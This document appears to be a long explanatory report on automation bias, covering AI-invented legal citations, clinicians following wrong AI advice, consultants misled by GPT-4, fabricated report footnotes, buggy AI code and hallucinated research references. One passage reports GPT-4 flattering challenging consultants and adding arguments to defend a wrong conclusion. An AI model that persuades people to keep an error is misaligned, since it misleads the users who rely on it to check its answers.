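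People without legal training may not know how to check citations. In an earlier tax appeal that Sharp summarizes, a woman representing herself submitted nine invented decisions, which she said came from a friend in a solicitor's office. She asked how the tribunal could be sure that the tax authority's cases were genuine, and she had not heard of the free websites that publish case law. She was therefore unlikely to catch an error, even though checking was easy.

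All these people were explaining themselves to someone who could punish them. In England, a lawyer is in contempt only if she knew that the material was false or did not honestly believe it was true, so pleading ignorance is safer than admitting doubts. Judge Castel found that, to get more time, LoDuca had lied about being on vacation, and he rejected Schwartz's claim to have misunderstood the standard abbreviation for a series of law reports. The reasons the lawyers gave are therefore better evidence of what they hoped a judge would accept than of what they were thinking.

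### Errors after a warning

Lawyers sometimes fail to check citations even after a warning, so not knowing that AI invents cases can't be the only reason. Sharp describes an American case, *Lacey v. State Farm*, in which a judge pointed out two false citations in a brief. The lawyers removed those two and refiled the brief with about half a dozen other AI errors still in it. By then they knew that the research was unreliable and that the judge was looking up their citations.

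Lee reports that in August 2026 an English disciplinary tribunal struck off a foreign lawyer who had used AI again after the first errors came to light. The lawyer also had a criminal conviction, but the tribunal stated that it would have struck him off for the AI errors alone. In a Minnesota case about deepfakes, even an expert witness on the dangers of AI and misinformation used AI to draft his report and cited academic articles that did not exist.

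Such cases are a small and unusual selection, but they are hard to explain by ignorance or by the effort of looking up a citation. In January 2024 the Bar Council, which represents English barristers, had told them to verify AI output rather than take it on trust. Sharp concluded that publishing guidance was not enough on its own.

### How often legal AI tools are wrong

Lawyers who assumed that AI answers were reliable before current models were badly mistaken. The Conversation's *hallucinated cases are affecting lawyers careers* cites research that found hallucination rates of 58% to 88% on specific legal queries. Specialized research tools did better. Many of them use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a collection of legal documents and then writes an answer based on what it finds. A 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling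 Hallucinations*, found that such tools still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

If errors occurred independently, a lawyer who asked ten questions would have had about an 84% chance of receiving at least one hallucination at a rate of 17% per answer. At 1% per answer, the chance would still be about 10%. These rates include false statements about real cases as well as invented citations. They also describe older systems, and both models and tools have improved a great deal since.

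Hicks describes a newer test in which Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers, examined whole briefs written by AI. Even the strongest models sometimes conceded points that the client did not need to give up, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that courts had since set aside. Those decisions are real, so looking up the citations would not reveal the problem. Hicks gives no rates for these mistakes.

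### Real cases that don't support the point

Hicks's organization, the Free Law Project, runs a free lookup tool and a service for software developers that compares citations with more than 18 million in its collection. Both can show that a case doesn't exist, but someone has to read a real case to find out whether it supports the point a lawyer cites it for.

The £89.4 million claim cited both invented and misdescribed cases. A court assistant listed 45 citations, of which 18 were to cases that did not exist. Many of the other 27 lacked the quoted passages, did not support the argument or had nothing to do with the subject. At three minutes each, looking up all 45 would take about two and a quarter hours. If reading a decision takes half an hour, reading the 27 real ones would take another thirteen and a half hours. At $400 an hour, that reading would cost $5,400, more than the whole penalty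 in *Mata*. Cost is therefore a much better explanation for why lawyers don't check that a case is described correctly than for why they don't check that it exists.

A misdescribed case is also less likely to arouse suspicion, because a reader who looks it up finds a real decision. In another tax appeal, a man who used AI to help write his arguments cited several genuine cases. The tribunal had to consider their contents before it could conclude that none supported him.

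Sharp's judgment contains a small error of this type, though there is no sign that AI was involved. Its summary of *Mata* says the judge imposed $5,000 on each of the two lawyers and on their firm. The order in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* (2023) imposes a single $5,000 penalty on all three together. The citation leads to a real case and the sum is familiar, so a lawyer would have to read the order to notice the difference.

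## Wrong AI advice in medicine

A lawyer can find out in minutes whether a case exists, but a doctor who doubts an AI's reading of a scan usually has no database to check it against, so she has to judge the scan again herself. Researchers can still study how doctors respond to wrong advice by using scans and written cases whose answers the researchers already know.

### Radiologists and an invented AI

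In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI, though no such system existed. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

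| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made little difference when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as inexperienced ones to give the correct rating, though they still gave the wrong one more than half the time.

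These figures compare ratings made after right suggestions with ratings made after wrong ones, not with unaided ratings. The drop of about 60 points among inexperienced radiologists therefore combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the ratings.

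In a smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine people read 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without. On some scans the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23% with it. The figure for moderately experienced readers fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings. The three groups did about equally well on these scans without AI, so the experienced readers seem to have done better with it because they kept to their own judgment.

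An AI can also miss a cancer. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. They found a median of 71% of the cancers that the AI missed when they read without it, but only 39% when they read with it. These are omission errors, like those of the students whose automated aid failed to alert them to an event. The readers' eye movements changed only when the prompts were wrong. This is rare direct evidence that bad advice can affect how clinicians examine a scan as well as what they conclude. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

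Clinicians change their minds after seeing AI output for different reasons. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they had changed their ratings. Sometimes the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and about as often they trusted it more than their first judgment. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. Residents can look at the image again when the AI points out something they missed, but they can change a rating or their confidence out of trust without doing so.

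Doctors may respond similarly to wrong advice from AI and from people. In an experiment Sánchez cites, the same incorrect advice reduced doctors' diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount whether researchers attributed it to an AI or a human expert. This is a reason to doubt Shaw and Nave's proposal that AI advice needs its own "System 3".

### Wrong diagnoses from a chatbot

In the summer of 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan took part in a randomized trial described in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations as well as their usual resources. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

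Doctors who received error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those whose recommendations contained planted errors scored 73.3%. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group. After statistical adjustment, the gaps were 14.0 percentage points for reasoning and 18.3 for first-choice diagnosis.

Both groups received the same advice on three of the cases. If the planted errors affected scores only on the cases that contained them, the gap in reasoning scores on those cases was about 28 points. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so some doctors never saw the wrong advice.

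The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors with wrong advice did worse than they would have done alone. It also had no untrained group, so, as Sánchez points out, it shows that 20 hours of training didn't prevent the problem, but not whether the training reduced it.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 doctors in dermatology, from 21 countries, to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. They recorded each answer before showing the doctor the choice of an AI system called CORA and the passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook. The doctors judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own.

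Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The table splits this result by whether CORA was right, using the published counts.

| | Decisions | Doctor right before seeing CORA's answer | Doctor right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| CORA wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |
| All | 736 | 521 (71%) | 608 (83%) |

When CORA was wrong, doctors gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers they had started with. Their accuracy still improved overall because CORA was right 87.5% of the time, and they would have done even better by copying all of its answers.

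Whether doctors kept a correct answer depended strongly on what they thought of the citations. They gave up 15 of 23 correct answers when they judged that at least one cited passage supported CORA's wrong answer, and 2 of 25 when they judged that none did. When CORA was right, they corrected 77% of their own errors if they saw support in the passages and 34% if they didn't.

These doctors had looked at the evidence, so they weren't accepting answers unread. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the facts needed to answer the question. Lawyers face the same problem when a cited case is real but doesn't support the point. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the links led to mostly accurate pages that could contradict the chatbot. But CORA's doctors saw only passages that the AI had selected to support its answer, and the researchers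 had told them not to consult anything else.

The evidence on citations is limited. Doctors rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have found a passage supportive because the answer had already persuaded them. The researchers didn't randomly vary citation quality or include a version without citations. Doctors also answered each question twice, and some may have improved simply by reconsidering it.

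### What a 7% error rate can hide

Automation bias can look rare if researchers count it as a share of all decisions. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI. In 38 of 560 assessments, they first placed the percentage on the correct side of a 25% threshold, then switched to the AI's wrong answer. The paper reports this as an automation bias rate of about 7%.

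But the 560 assessments include those where the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start, and bad advice could not have overturned a correct judgment in either case. Calculated the same way, the rate in the study by Chanda and colleagues would be 17 out of 736, or 2.3%, even though doctors gave up 35% of their correct answers when CORA disagreed with them and was wrong.

The pathology experiment also tested time pressure. The rate stayed at about 7%, but the experts' estimates were further from the truth when they followed wrong advice in a hurry.

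### Correct advice that doctors don't use

Doctors can also fail to benefit from an AI that is usually right. In a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, 50 doctors worked through complex written cases with or without access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The trial didn't measure why the doctors gained so little. Goh and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first ideas, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. The last two would be underreliance on the AI, which Berger and colleagues also found in people's judgments on subjects such as skin cancer.

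Later trials have had better results. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors using GPT-4 scored higher in a trial on managing patients' care, though they took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second. But doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial.

Sánchez proposes that AI helps most when doctors can easily check its output. A radiologist can inspect a marked spot on a mammogram in moments, while checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This proposal fits the cost-benefit model, but none of these trials tested it.

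### What people and chatbots fail to tell each other

Patients who ask a chatbot about their symptoms also face the difficulty of deciding what to tell it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 people in Britain to imagine medical scenarios, such as a sudden, severe headache on a night out. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use one of three language models or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web searches and their own knowledge.

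When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models identified a relevant condition much less often. The table shows how often a relevant condition came up at each stage.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
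| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

Some of the loss occurred because the models lacked important information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant's first message left out important details, though in seven of those the participant mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. When two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

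When a model did mention a relevant condition, participants left it out of their final answer around half of the time or more. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7% were correct, so they chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

The odds of naming conditions correctly were 1.76 times as high for participants without a language model as for those with one. The groups did not clearly differ in choosing a course of action. Across the study, people chose correctly about 43% of the time, and all groups tended to underestimate how serious the situation was.

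Many participants had a correct suggestion on the screen and didn't use it, so believing wrong answers doesn't explain all of their errors. Bean and colleagues didn't record what participants would have answered before using the chatbot, so we can't divide the errors into overreliance and underreliance. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another held back some symptoms and used them to test the chatbot's suggestions, which is a sensible check.

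The participants were healthy volunteers paid £2.25 to act as patients, and someone with a real headache might describe it more fully and ask more questions. The researchers collected the data in 2024, and current models are much stronger. A better model could ask about symptoms the user left out, but better medical knowledge alone wouldn't fix the problem, since the older models already named a relevant condition in nearly every case when given all the facts.

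### A rule that decides how closely to look

Patients have benefited from AI in breast screening, where a fixed rule determines how much scrutiny each scan gets. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI.

Without AI, two radiologists read every woman's scans. With AI, the software first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, whether or not the first had any doubts. Radiologists could see the score, and the software also marked suspicious spots on examinations that scored 8 or more.

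Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Either way, 98.5% of women without cancer correctly got the all-clear. The scan-reading workload fell by 44% with AI, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

The 80.5% and 73.8% depend on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years. They count as cancers that screening missed. Per 1,000 women, the results were:

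| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The fall in interval cancers was small enough to be due to chance, so most of the improvement in the detection rate comes from the extra cancers found at screening. Women were assigned to AI at random, so both groups should have had about the same number of cancers to find. Without AI, many of the extra cancers would therefore probably have stayed undetected for at least two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some might be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused illness. The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis.

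The trial also didn't test how radiologists respond when the AI is wrong. If the software gives a cancer a low score, only one radiologist reads the scan, and she can see the score. The eye-tracking study suggests that seeing a low score could make her more likely to miss the cancer. The trial shows that any such losses were smaller than the gains in detection. It tested the rule, the scores and the marks only in combination.

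### Working without the AI again

Regular use of AI might also weaken the skills doctors need to catch its mistakes. Sánchez found only one study with direct evidence on this, by Budzyń and colleagues, from four Polish centers that perform colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel). The centers had introduced AI that highlights possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The researchers compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after.

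The 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those 648 patients. The true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

One explanation is that endoscopists got used to the AI directing their attention and watched the screen less closely without it. But the researchers didn't assign the AI at random, so the patients examined without it may have differed before and after the AI was introduced, or something else may have changed between the two periods. Three months is also too short to show whether a loss of skill would last.

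The evidence on beginners points the other way. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that people who trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than those who trained without it, though the study covered only six endoscopists. AI also helps while doctors are using it. In a randomized trial of 685 patients that Sánchez reviews, it raised the share of examinations in which doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

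### Errors, reliance and harm to patients

The harm from wrong AI advice depends on how often the AI is wrong, how often clinicians follow the wrong advice, and how often the mistake then reaches a patient. Researchers have measured how often some systems are wrong. Hundreds of American hospitals were using a commercial tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that when researchers checked the tool against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. A doctor who sees one alert at a time can't easily notice such a pattern. Experiments with planted errors don't show how often AI is wrong in practice, because the researchers choose the error rate.

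The evidence on how often clinicians follow wrong AI advice comes mostly from test scans and written cases, where no patient is at risk. Clinicians may be more careful in a real clinic. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found strong automation bias mainly in studies that gave people unfamiliar tasks in which they had no stake. Three studies of experts doing tasks from their own work found much weaker evidence of it, and another four found none. The survey suggests that people doing the unfamiliar tasks lacked a reason to review the AI's advice properly. But the experts also knew more about their tasks, so their caution can't be attributed to the stakes alone.

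A randomized trial in real clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments. Software could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. This is some evidence against wholesale copying, but similarity on average doesn't show what doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

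Harm to patients is the least studied of the three. The Swedish trial followed real patients but measured the effect of the whole screening method, not of wrong advice. Sánchez cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. A claim doesn't establish that the AI was wrong or that it caused the injury.

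We also can't estimate the harm by multiplying the AI's error rate in one study by the rate at which doctors followed wrong advice in another, because how often doctors follow wrong advice may depend on how often the AI is wrong. A radiologist whose AI is wrong on 12 of 40 scans may become wary of it, while one whose AI is wrong once in 1,000 scans has little reason to expect the next mistake.

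## Unchecked AI output in consulting, software and research

Mistakes in a consultant's report, a published article or a program that seems to work can go unnoticed for months because few people have a reason to test them. Mistakes in law and radiology are more likely to be discovered, since opposing lawyers have a reason to look up each other's citations and a missed cancer often causes symptoms later.

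### A business case built to mislead GPT-4

In 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, who also ran the experiment with recruiters, and his colleagues tested 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG). They randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) summarizes the results.

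About half of the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe, a task that suited the model. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher.

The other consultants had to advise a fictional company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. The researchers designed this task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong without careful guidance. A spreadsheet seemed to contain all the necessary data, but notes from interviews with company insiders included details that changed the conclusion. Given the instructions and all the material, GPT-4 recommended the wrong brand.

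Without AI, 84.5% of consultants chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those given GPT-4 and 60% of those given both GPT-4 and the introduction to prompts. The introduction didn't help, though a rough calculation suggests the gap between the two GPT-4 groups could be due to chance.

Across both GPT-4 groups, about 35 in 100 consultants chose the wrong brand. Around 15 in 100 would probably have done so anyway, so access to GPT-4 added about 19 wrong answers per 100 people. The researchers picked a question GPT-4 would fail, so these figures don't measure how often it was wrong in ordinary consulting work.

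The consultants had more at stake than most participants in experiments. Their performance could affect their annual bonuses, and the researchers promised to commend the top 20% to their supervisors. Because everyone had the same incentives, the experiment can't show whether the incentives made people more careful, but they did not prevent the drop in correct answers.

### Consultants who questioned the answer

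Harvard Business School blames the wrong answers on overreliance. *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) describes nearly 5,000 exchanges between GPT-4 and 244 consultants, apparently from the same experiment. The exchanges give some idea of how closely the consultants examined GPT-4's analysis.

In the study, 27% of the consultants handed over the whole task and accepted the results with few or no changes. Another 60% worked with GPT-4 throughout, often challenging what it wrote. The remaining 14% used it only for selected parts and kept control of the analysis. This last group was the most accurate, but the consultants chose their own way of working, so its members may have been better analysts to begin with.

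Uncritical copying can't explain all the wrong answers. Even if all of the 27% who handed over the task chose the wrong brand, they would account for only about three quarters of the errors, assuming these are the same consultants. Candelon and colleagues report that some of the others asked GPT-4 to check its own work and found its defense of a wrong answer convincing.

Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a closer study of 72 BCG consultants who questioned GPT-4 to check its answer. At first the model added more statistics to support its conclusion. If they persisted, it apologized and flattered them but kept its conclusion, then tried a wider range of arguments. Unlike the chatbot in Liu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 had no instructions to defend its errors.

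Walsh describes the model's arguments but doesn't report how many consultants gave in to them. The consultants used the version of GPT-4 available in spring 2023, and newer models may respond differently when challenged.

### Deloitte's footnotes

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the department's computer system for enforcing the conditions of welfare payments. Deloitte's 237-page report, dated 4 July 2025, cited several works that did not exist.

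*Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025) describes how Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed a book cited in the report and attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor there. He had never heard of the book, its title was outside her field, and he thought it sounded "preposterous". A reader who didn't know Crawford's work would have had little reason to question the footnote.

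On 22 August, seven weeks after the date on the report, a journalist asked the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations about the errors. In the enquiry, which the department later released, the journalist listed two books and an article that did not seem to exist, and a real article with the wrong title. The journalist added that the real article argued against strict welfare conditions, though Deloitte had cited it to justify a point about system design.

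Deloitte explained the errors in a letter that the Department of Finance released. After finishing the review, its staff had given an AI tool their source list and draft citations, and asked it to complete and format them. They had also used AI to shorten a summary of a court case. Staff may have seen this as clerical work that couldn't affect the report's substance and so needed less checking. But a language model asked to complete a citation may invent the missing details.

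According to the letter, the whole team had been trained on AI, including the need to compare its output with the sources. Staff had reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. In a letter of apology six weeks later, Deloitte (2025) wrote that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". These statements could both be true if staff reviewed the output but didn't meet the firm's own rules. Neither statement establishes whether anyone tried to find the cited works.

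The department demanded that Deloitte return the final installment, A$97,587. According to *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), a press release from the Greens, an Australian political party, Deloitte refunded this sum from its A$440,000 fee. The government still paid about A$342,000, and its officials spent weeks dealing with the errors. Deloitte mentioned "appropriate actions" under its internal policies but no specific penalty for its staff. It maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations.

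Similar cases have followed. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that a Deloitte health report for a Canadian province also cited studies that did not exist. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, then examined reports that other large firms had published to promote their expertise. Going Concern, an accounting news site, describes its analysis of a KPMG report on AI and customer experience:

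| KPMG's citations | Number |
|---|---|
| Accurate | 5 |
| Real source with an altered title or other false details | 28 |
| Too vague or flawed to settle | 12 |

KPMG published the report in October 2025, about eight months before Moon's *A report on the benefits of AI* (2026) covered the findings. eWeek's *GPTZero Flags Suspected AI Content and False Citations in PwC Reports* describes similar problems in four reports by PwC Middle East. Cawley's *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations* (2026) reports that Accenture was accused in November 2026 of publishing a paper with as many as 15 fictitious citations and case studies.

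GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such errors, though the Financial Times verified its findings about PwC. These reports are not a random sample, so KPMG's 5 accurate citations out of 45 can't be used to estimate how common invented sources are in consulting.

### Code that runs but gives the wrong result

Programmers, unlike consultants, can check AI output by running it. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025), a review of earlier studies, found that bugs were widespread. The most common were functional bugs, where code does the wrong thing, and stability bugs. The review attributes a substantial share of these bugs to hallucination. Error rates depend on the model and the task, so a single figure would mean little.

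A crash is easy to notice, but a program can also run smoothly and return a plausible wrong number. Suppose a bank charges 2% interest on one-year loans and 4% on three-year loans, and wants software to estimate the two-year rate. A straight line between the two rates gives 3%. Another method, which assumes that the rate grows by the same proportion each year, gives 2.83%. If the bank's rules require the second method and the AI uses the first, a customer borrowing $1 million pays about $1,700 too much each year. A reviewer has to know the bank's rules to notice the error.

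*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested whether AI reviewers could catch such errors by planting one bug in each of several short functions and asking models to review them. Claude found all five textbook bugs every time, including one in the rule for leap years at the turn of a century. But for bugs that required knowledge of a particular business or field to recognize, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the function. One function used the wrong method to estimate a rate between known values. In all five reviews of it, the AI raised a different concern and declared the code correct.

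The researchers then gave five functions of this harder kind to four models from three families, and detection again ranged from 0% to 100%. Having a second AI review the code therefore works well for familiar mistakes but is unreliable when the code doesn't contain the information needed to judge it. Written examples of correct results can supply that information.

Human reviewers also miss many such errors. Dissanayake and colleagues found that the programmers they observed fixed 39% of the errors that automated checks had missed, though programmers probably catch a larger share of all errors in AI-written code.

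Logs of how often developers accept AI suggestions unchanged can't replace this kind of test. Candelon and colleagues point out that someone who accepts the first answer can look the same in such data as someone who accepts one after many rounds of revision. A developer may also accept a suggestion just to run it, then delete it if it fails.

### References to papers that don't exist

Researchers have counted invented references much more thoroughly in published papers than in consulting reports. The main difficulty is telling an invented reference from one that contains a typing error or cites an obscure work. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of papers on computing education, narrowed its search to 464 suspicious references, checked them by hand, and confirmed only 30 as invented, in 14 papers. The researchers applied a strict standard, so some of the other 434 may also have been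 invented, but counting all 464 could have overstated the problem about fifteenfold.

Confirmed inventions at the field's SIGCSE Technical Symposium rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. The 17 came from only seven publications, so they may reflect the habits of a few groups of authors.

False alarms matter even more in large studies. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares the two largest counts. In the first, published in The Lancet, Topaz and colleagues examined 125.6 million references in about 2.5 million biomedical papers and found 4,046 fabricated ones. A method that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 genuine references would produce about 12,600 false alarms in a collection of that size, about three times the number of fabrications they reported.

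| Period | Biomedical papers with a fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| Early 2026 | 1 in 277 |

The second study, by Zhao and colleagues, covered 111 million references in four collections of papers. It estimated that about 147,000 hallucinated references appeared in 2025, 36 times as many as Topaz and colleagues found in just over three years. Topaz and colleagues counted references they identified as fabricated, while Zhao and colleagues estimated a total. The studies also cover different papers, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from their methods. Both found a steep rise, which Zhao and colleagues found came mainly after mid-2024.

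Experts on AI also fail to check its output, although they are more likely than most people to know that language models invent references. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined all papers from 2024 and 2025 at three leading conferences on language technology. Nearly 300 contained at least one reference to a work that doesn't exist, and half of these were at the most recent conference, EMNLP 2025. Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, describes a report of more than 100 invented citations in papers accepted at NeurIPS.

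Like Charlotin's database of court decisions, these counts leave out the fabrications that people caught in time, and they can't show how often AI invents references.

Looking up one reference is quick, but checking all of them takes a long time. The papers in the Lancet study had about 50 references each. At a minute per reference, an editor who checked every paper in early 2026 would have spent about 230 hours for each paper found to contain an invented reference. Authors can check much more efficiently because they know whether AI supplied their references. If one in ten AI-written reference lists contained an invented reference, checking only the AI-written lists would take a little over eight hours for each affected paper.

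### Trusting an AI-written literature review

An AI summary of 50 real papers is harder to check than a list of references, because checking it requires reading the papers. A systematic literature review follows a documented method for finding and selecting studies, to establish what the evidence on a question shows. Others build on the review without reading every study, so a mistake can spread.

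In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) tested CoSLR, a system that uses GPT-4o to help plan and write literature reviews. CoSLR requires the user to approve the search, select the papers and approve the final report, but the user can pass each checkpoint with a single confirmation, without reading anything.

The 63 participants, mostly researchers and students in software engineering, tried CoSLR for about 15 minutes. They then rated how much they trusted its summaries and reports "without additional human checking" on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.02. Thirty-five percent gave a 4 or 5, another 35% were neutral, and 30% gave a low rating.

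People who expected CoSLR to save them more time also tended to trust it more, but the correlation was weak (0.30). General enthusiasm for AI could explain both. Participants who identified as researchers were less likely to give high ratings (30.0%) than the others (43.5%), though that difference could be due to chance.

These ratings don't show that a third of users would skip checking. Islam and colleagues did not observe whether participants checked anything, and some may have understood "additional" to mean beyond the three required approvals. The researchers also did not measure how accurate the reports were, so we can't tell whether the high ratings were justified. Nobody completed a full review or had to sign one. About 70% of participants wanted more opportunities to intervene, which means many who liked the system still wanted to control what it produced.

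### How soon errors surface and who pays

The fields differ in how easily people can find an error and in who suffers if it is missed. The entries on software and on who suffers are partly inferences from how the work is organized.

| | When errors come to light | Cheap independent test | Who pays for a missed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | After seven weeks for Deloitte's citations and about eight months for KPMG's; perhaps never for bad advice | Looking up a citation; none for a recommendation | Mainly the client and the people its decisions affect; the firm if someone notices |
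| Software | At once if the code crashes; much later if the result looks plausible | Running the code, if someone knows what the result should be | The programmer if it fails early; colleagues and users if it fails later |
| Research | When a reader looks up a reference or repeats the work | Looking up a reference; none for a summary of many papers | Readers and later researchers; the authors if someone notices |

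A consultant's recommendation is the hardest of these to test. A company that invests in the wrong brand never sees what the other brand would have earned, and it may blame poor sales on the economy. In the BCG experiment, the researchers knew the right answer only because they had written the case.

Citations are different, because Deloitte's staff and the researchers whose papers were affected could have looked them up. At three minutes each and A$300 an hour, checking 150 references would cost A$2,250, which is worthwhile if the firm sees more than about a 2.3% chance of losing a final installment of A$97,587. But an employee formatting footnotes late in a project would have to spend her own time checking and wouldn't pay the refund, so she stands to lose less from a bad citation than her firm does.

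Programmers who skip the check also get more feedback than consultants or researchers who do. A programmer whose code crashes learns within minutes that the AI was wrong and has reason to be more careful with its next suggestion. A consultant or researcher who cites an invented paper may never find out, and may go on trusting the AI. But running code reveals only the errors that make it fail. If an AI's code nearly always runs, programmers may come to trust it on questions that running it can't settle, such as which method a bank uses to calculate interest.

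## Procedures that make people check

Programmers test AI-written code partly because they have to run it anyway. In other kinds of work, a designer or an employer can build a check into the procedure, for instance by making people answer a question themselves before they see the AI's answer, or by having a second person approve the AI's answer. Many organizations simply warn users that AI can make mistakes.

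### General and specific warnings

General warnings are meant to make people more skeptical. They are easy to display, but they had the weakest and most mixed effects in the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed.

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested a warning with 186 medical students. The students read three cases and chose between two diagnoses for each. They then saw an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other diagnosis was correct, and could change their answer. Students who saw the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info" changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who didn't.

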